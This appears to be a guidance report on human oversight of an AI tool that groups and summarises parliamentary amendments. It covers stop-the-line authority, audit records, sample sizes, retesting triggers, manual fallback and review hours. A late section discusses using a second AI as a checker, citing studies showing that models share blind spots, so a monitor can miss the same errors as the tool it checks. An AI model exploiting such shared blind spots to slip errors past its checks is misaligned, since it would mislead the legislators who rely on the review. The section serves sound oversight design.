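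Any reviewer can pause the tool, because the person who first sees a pattern may be a junior clerk. The EDPS checklist calls this "stop-the-line" authority and says that people must be able to use it without reprisal. Party representatives don't have this power, since they could use it to delay the bill. The head of the legal service, who did not buy the tool, has the power to withdraw it. The IPU wants parliaments to assign this power in advance.

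At least a day before the vote, a member whose amendment is due to be added to a group receives both texts and the lawyers' reasons for the grouping. To object, the member states in a sentence how the amendments' effects differ. The senior clerk answers within two hours and, if in doubt, gives the amendment its own vote. A party that has tabled 500 near-identical amendments could object to every grouping, so the clerk may answer objections to a whole series at once.

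When a fault gets through, the chamber investigates the procedure as well as the person who approved the output. The EDPS compares this with air accidents, where the label "pilot error" can hide poor training, bad procedures or a confusing cockpit. It also suggests a maximum workload per shift, which would have helped the clerk who had 300 summaries to check in one evening.

### What to record

The chamber can answer most later questions about the tool only if it has kept the right records. For each output, the log should contain:

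- the amendment, the version of the law it changes, and the tool's output;
- the model's name and version, the similarity threshold, the instructions it received and the date;
- whether a person checked the output, how, for how long, and whether another AI system helped;
- why this output came up for review: a possible lost vote, the random sample, the hand-picked sample, a seeded error or a complaint;
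- any correction, with its cause, its seriousness and the time that passed before someone found the fault.

Several of these items come from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes that AI companies keep similar records of work their own systems produce. The time spent on each check is particularly useful because it helps explain a rise in the share of outputs that people leave unchanged. The Italian Chamber uses that share to measure the success of its labels. If the average check drops from 10 minutes to 40 seconds while the share rises, the chamber has reason to suspect that people have stopped reading carefully.

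The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of the share of logged decisions to audit, and recommends a sample that includes different kinds of outcome. For this bill, that would be 500 of 5,000 items, close to the 498 calculated above. But a fixed percentage doesn't work for every bill. For one with 200 amendments, 10% is 20 items, and reviewers who notice 60% of faults would have only an 11% chance of finding any fault if 1% of the amendments were faulty.

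The checklist also recommends independent audits that cover the reviewers as well as the software. A national audit office might carry out these audits for a parliament, perhaps by rereading 50 items a year that reviewers have already checked. But many audit offices report to parliament and might hesitate to criticise it.

### When to test again

A good test result applies only to the tool and the kind of text that staff tested. The chamber therefore keeps a reference set of 200 amendments for which lawyers have agreed on the right groups and summaries. It repeats the test after certain events.

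| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The new version may make different mistakes | Run the reference set and read every output that has changed |
| New legislature | Drafting habits and political language change | Replace part of the reference set with new amendments |
| New type of bill | A tool that handles sums well may misread criminal penalties | Fully check the first 100 outputs |
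| Cluster of corrections | Several faults may have the same cause | Search all outputs for the same feature, then retest |

Litvak (2026) notes in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that companies change some models without changing their names. The data team can check for such changes by running the same 20 amendments through the system every morning and looking for unexpected differences. The EDPS also wants institutions to re-evaluate their oversight whenever the system changes, because reviewers may have learned to look for the old version's faults.

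A new legislature is on the list because of the changes in drafting language that Palmirani and colleagues describe. They add that a system inherited from an earlier parliament can limit a new one's autonomy if nobody can adapt it. Therefore, after an election, the new cross-party panel should decide again whether to use the tool.

A cluster of corrections needs a definition agreed in advance, or people will argue about it during the debate. If reviewers normally correct two items in 100, six or more corrections in 100 items would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so six could trigger a new test. Two corrections with the same cause are enough to start a search for similar errors. If the tool has twice ignored the word "except", staff can run a text search that finds every amendment containing the word in seconds.

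### Working without the tool

Pausing the tool is realistic only if the chamber can continue without it. Palmirani and colleagues base this on a constitutional principle they call continuity of power, which requires public authorities to function without interruption. A parliament that depends too heavily on AI might be unable to resume normal work quickly after a failure. They conclude that the principle limits both complete automation of procedures and total replacement of administrative staff.

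Sorting and summarising 5,000 amendments by hand, at ten minutes each, would take the invented chamber's staff 833 hours, and they have 420. Its fallback is therefore simpler than its normal procedure. Staff arrange the amendments by the number of the article they change. Amendments that the lawyers have already confirmed as equivalent stay together, and all others get their own vote. Even if every group is broken up, the 600 extra votes would take five hours at 30 seconds each, which is inconvenient but possible. Members use the sponsors' explanations instead of AI summaries, with a warning that the explanations may be one-sided.

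This wouldn't work for the 82 million amendments the Italian Senate once received in a day. For that many, the parties need to agree beforehand on another rule, such as a limited number of priority amendments for each group. If they wait until the tool has failed, the majority will choose a rule knowing whose amendments it would remove.

The chamber also has to deal with the tool's earlier outputs. Staff recheck every group that has not yet come to a vote and mark unchecked summaries as unreliable. They give the chair a list of the groups the chamber has already voted on, and the rules of procedure determine whether the chamber can reopen any of them.

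Staff need practice to review AI outputs well. Once a session, they could handle a small bill entirely by hand and compare their result with the tool's. The European Data Protection Supervisor similarly suggests periodically testing people's decisions without the system's support. Working by hand would also give junior clerks some of the experience they lose when software does the sorting.

### Whether review cancels the time saved

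The whole procedure takes less than half as long as doing the work by hand.

| Task | Items | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First reading of amendments that could lose their vote | 600 | 100 |
| Second reading | 600 | 100 |
| Random sample | 498 | 83 |
| Hand-picked sample | 120 | 20 |
| Checking outputs with seeded errors | 50 | 8 |
| Preparing seeded errors, complaints, records and meetings | | 40 |
| Total | | 351 |

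The chamber saves 482 of the 833 hours that manual work would take and can finish before the vote. But this leaves 3,382 of the ungrouped amendments with summaries that no reviewer has compared with the text. The chamber should mark these summaries as unchecked, so that members know to read the amendment itself before relying on one.

With only two days before the vote, the same staff would have 168 hours. They could read the 600 amendments once, check the hand-picked sample and the first 100 random items in 137 hours, and finish the rest of the sample after the vote, too late for those results to help with this bill. The EDPS says this is a general weakness of sampling, which often finds errors only after they have had an effect.

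The objection is correct for small bills. Sorting 200 amendments by hand takes about 33 hours, while a sample of 498 takes 83 hours. For such bills, the chamber can combine samples from several bills or do the work without AI. The objection is also correct for bad tools. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design problem, and institutions should not use it until they have dealt with the risks.

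### Small parliaments

A parliament with three legal staff can't spend 351 hours on one bill, but it probably doesn't receive 5,000 amendments either. If it spreads a sample of 498 items over a year, it has to check about 42 a month, which takes seven hours. If it uses the tool only for low-stakes tasks such as subject labels, it could aim to detect a fault rate of 5%, which requires checking 99 items and takes about 17 hours.

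Parliaments can share some of the work. The IPU reports that their procedures differ greatly but tasks such as summarising and searching are much the same, so they can exchange tools and adapt them locally. The IPU's networks connect more than 50 parliaments. The Dutch Senate, which describes itself as small, wants to work with the country's other chamber on AI. Two chambers that pass the same laws could also share a reference set and have their lawyers review each other's samples.

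Parliaments in different countries could share software for drawing samples and managing seeded errors, but a lawyer from one could rarely judge the effect of an amendment in another. If a parliament bought this expertise from the company that supplies the tool, the company would be checking its own work. De Vrieze warns in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process* that parliaments often depend on a few employees or outside suppliers for their knowledge of AI. If a chamber has nobody who can check legal effect, it should use AI for searching and transcription and leave its clerks to group amendments.

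### A second AI as the checker

The most attractive alternative is to have a second AI system check the first. It is cheap, does not get tired and could read all 5,000 amendments. To test the idea, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI models and review services. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about four cents each, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. These results date from the first half of 2026, and newer models probably do better. An AI checker would clearly be useful, although the tasks are too different to compare these results directly with lawyers who notice 60% of faults.

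All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measurements. The systems were given only the altered papers, whereas a checker in the invented chamber would have the full amendment beside the summary. This should help, though Litvak cites an earlier study in which models were bad at spotting deleted passages even when they were given both versions.

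Litvak also did not measure false alarms. If a checker wrongly flagged 10% of the 3,382 unchecked summaries, lawyers would need 56 hours to clear them. The total would rise to 407 hours, just under the 420 available.

A more basic problem is that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI grader, even when instructed to pay attention to scope and negation, which an amendment expresses with words such as "only" and "not".

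Suppose the first tool makes 50 mistakes and the second catches 80% of those outside its own blind spots. If the tools share no blind spots, ten mistakes remain. If shared blind spots account for 25 of the mistakes, the second tool catches 20 of the other 25, and 30 remain. The tools agree on these 30, so nothing flags them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement does not show whether both models are right or both are wrong.

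A chamber could borrow a method from the same paper, which pairs each claim with its opposite so that exactly one of the two is true. A checker could separately assess "This tax exemption covers all retirement homes" and "This tax exemption does not cover all retirement homes". If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one, and a lawyer reviews the amendment. The method does not catch a checker that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

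AI and human checks appear to work best together. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the US food assistance programme. When the AI detected 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only the cases it flagged, and 25 met it when ordinary review continued as well. When the AI detected all of those errors, the figures were 21 and 27. The combination did better partly because ordinary reviewers also find errors in cases the AI did not flag. The simulation used assumed catch rates, so its results illustrate the reasoning more than they prove it.

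The invented chamber could therefore have a model from a different developer read the 3,382 summaries that no person has checked, alongside the full amendments and the laws they change. Lawyers would look at whatever it flags. They would also keep checking the random sample without seeing the flags, since the chamber could not otherwise tell what the second AI misses. The seeded errors can test the second AI too. If it caught 95% of missing conditions over several bills and the lawyers caught 60%, the chamber should let it do more of the checking and give the lawyers more time to write test cases and settle disputed ones.
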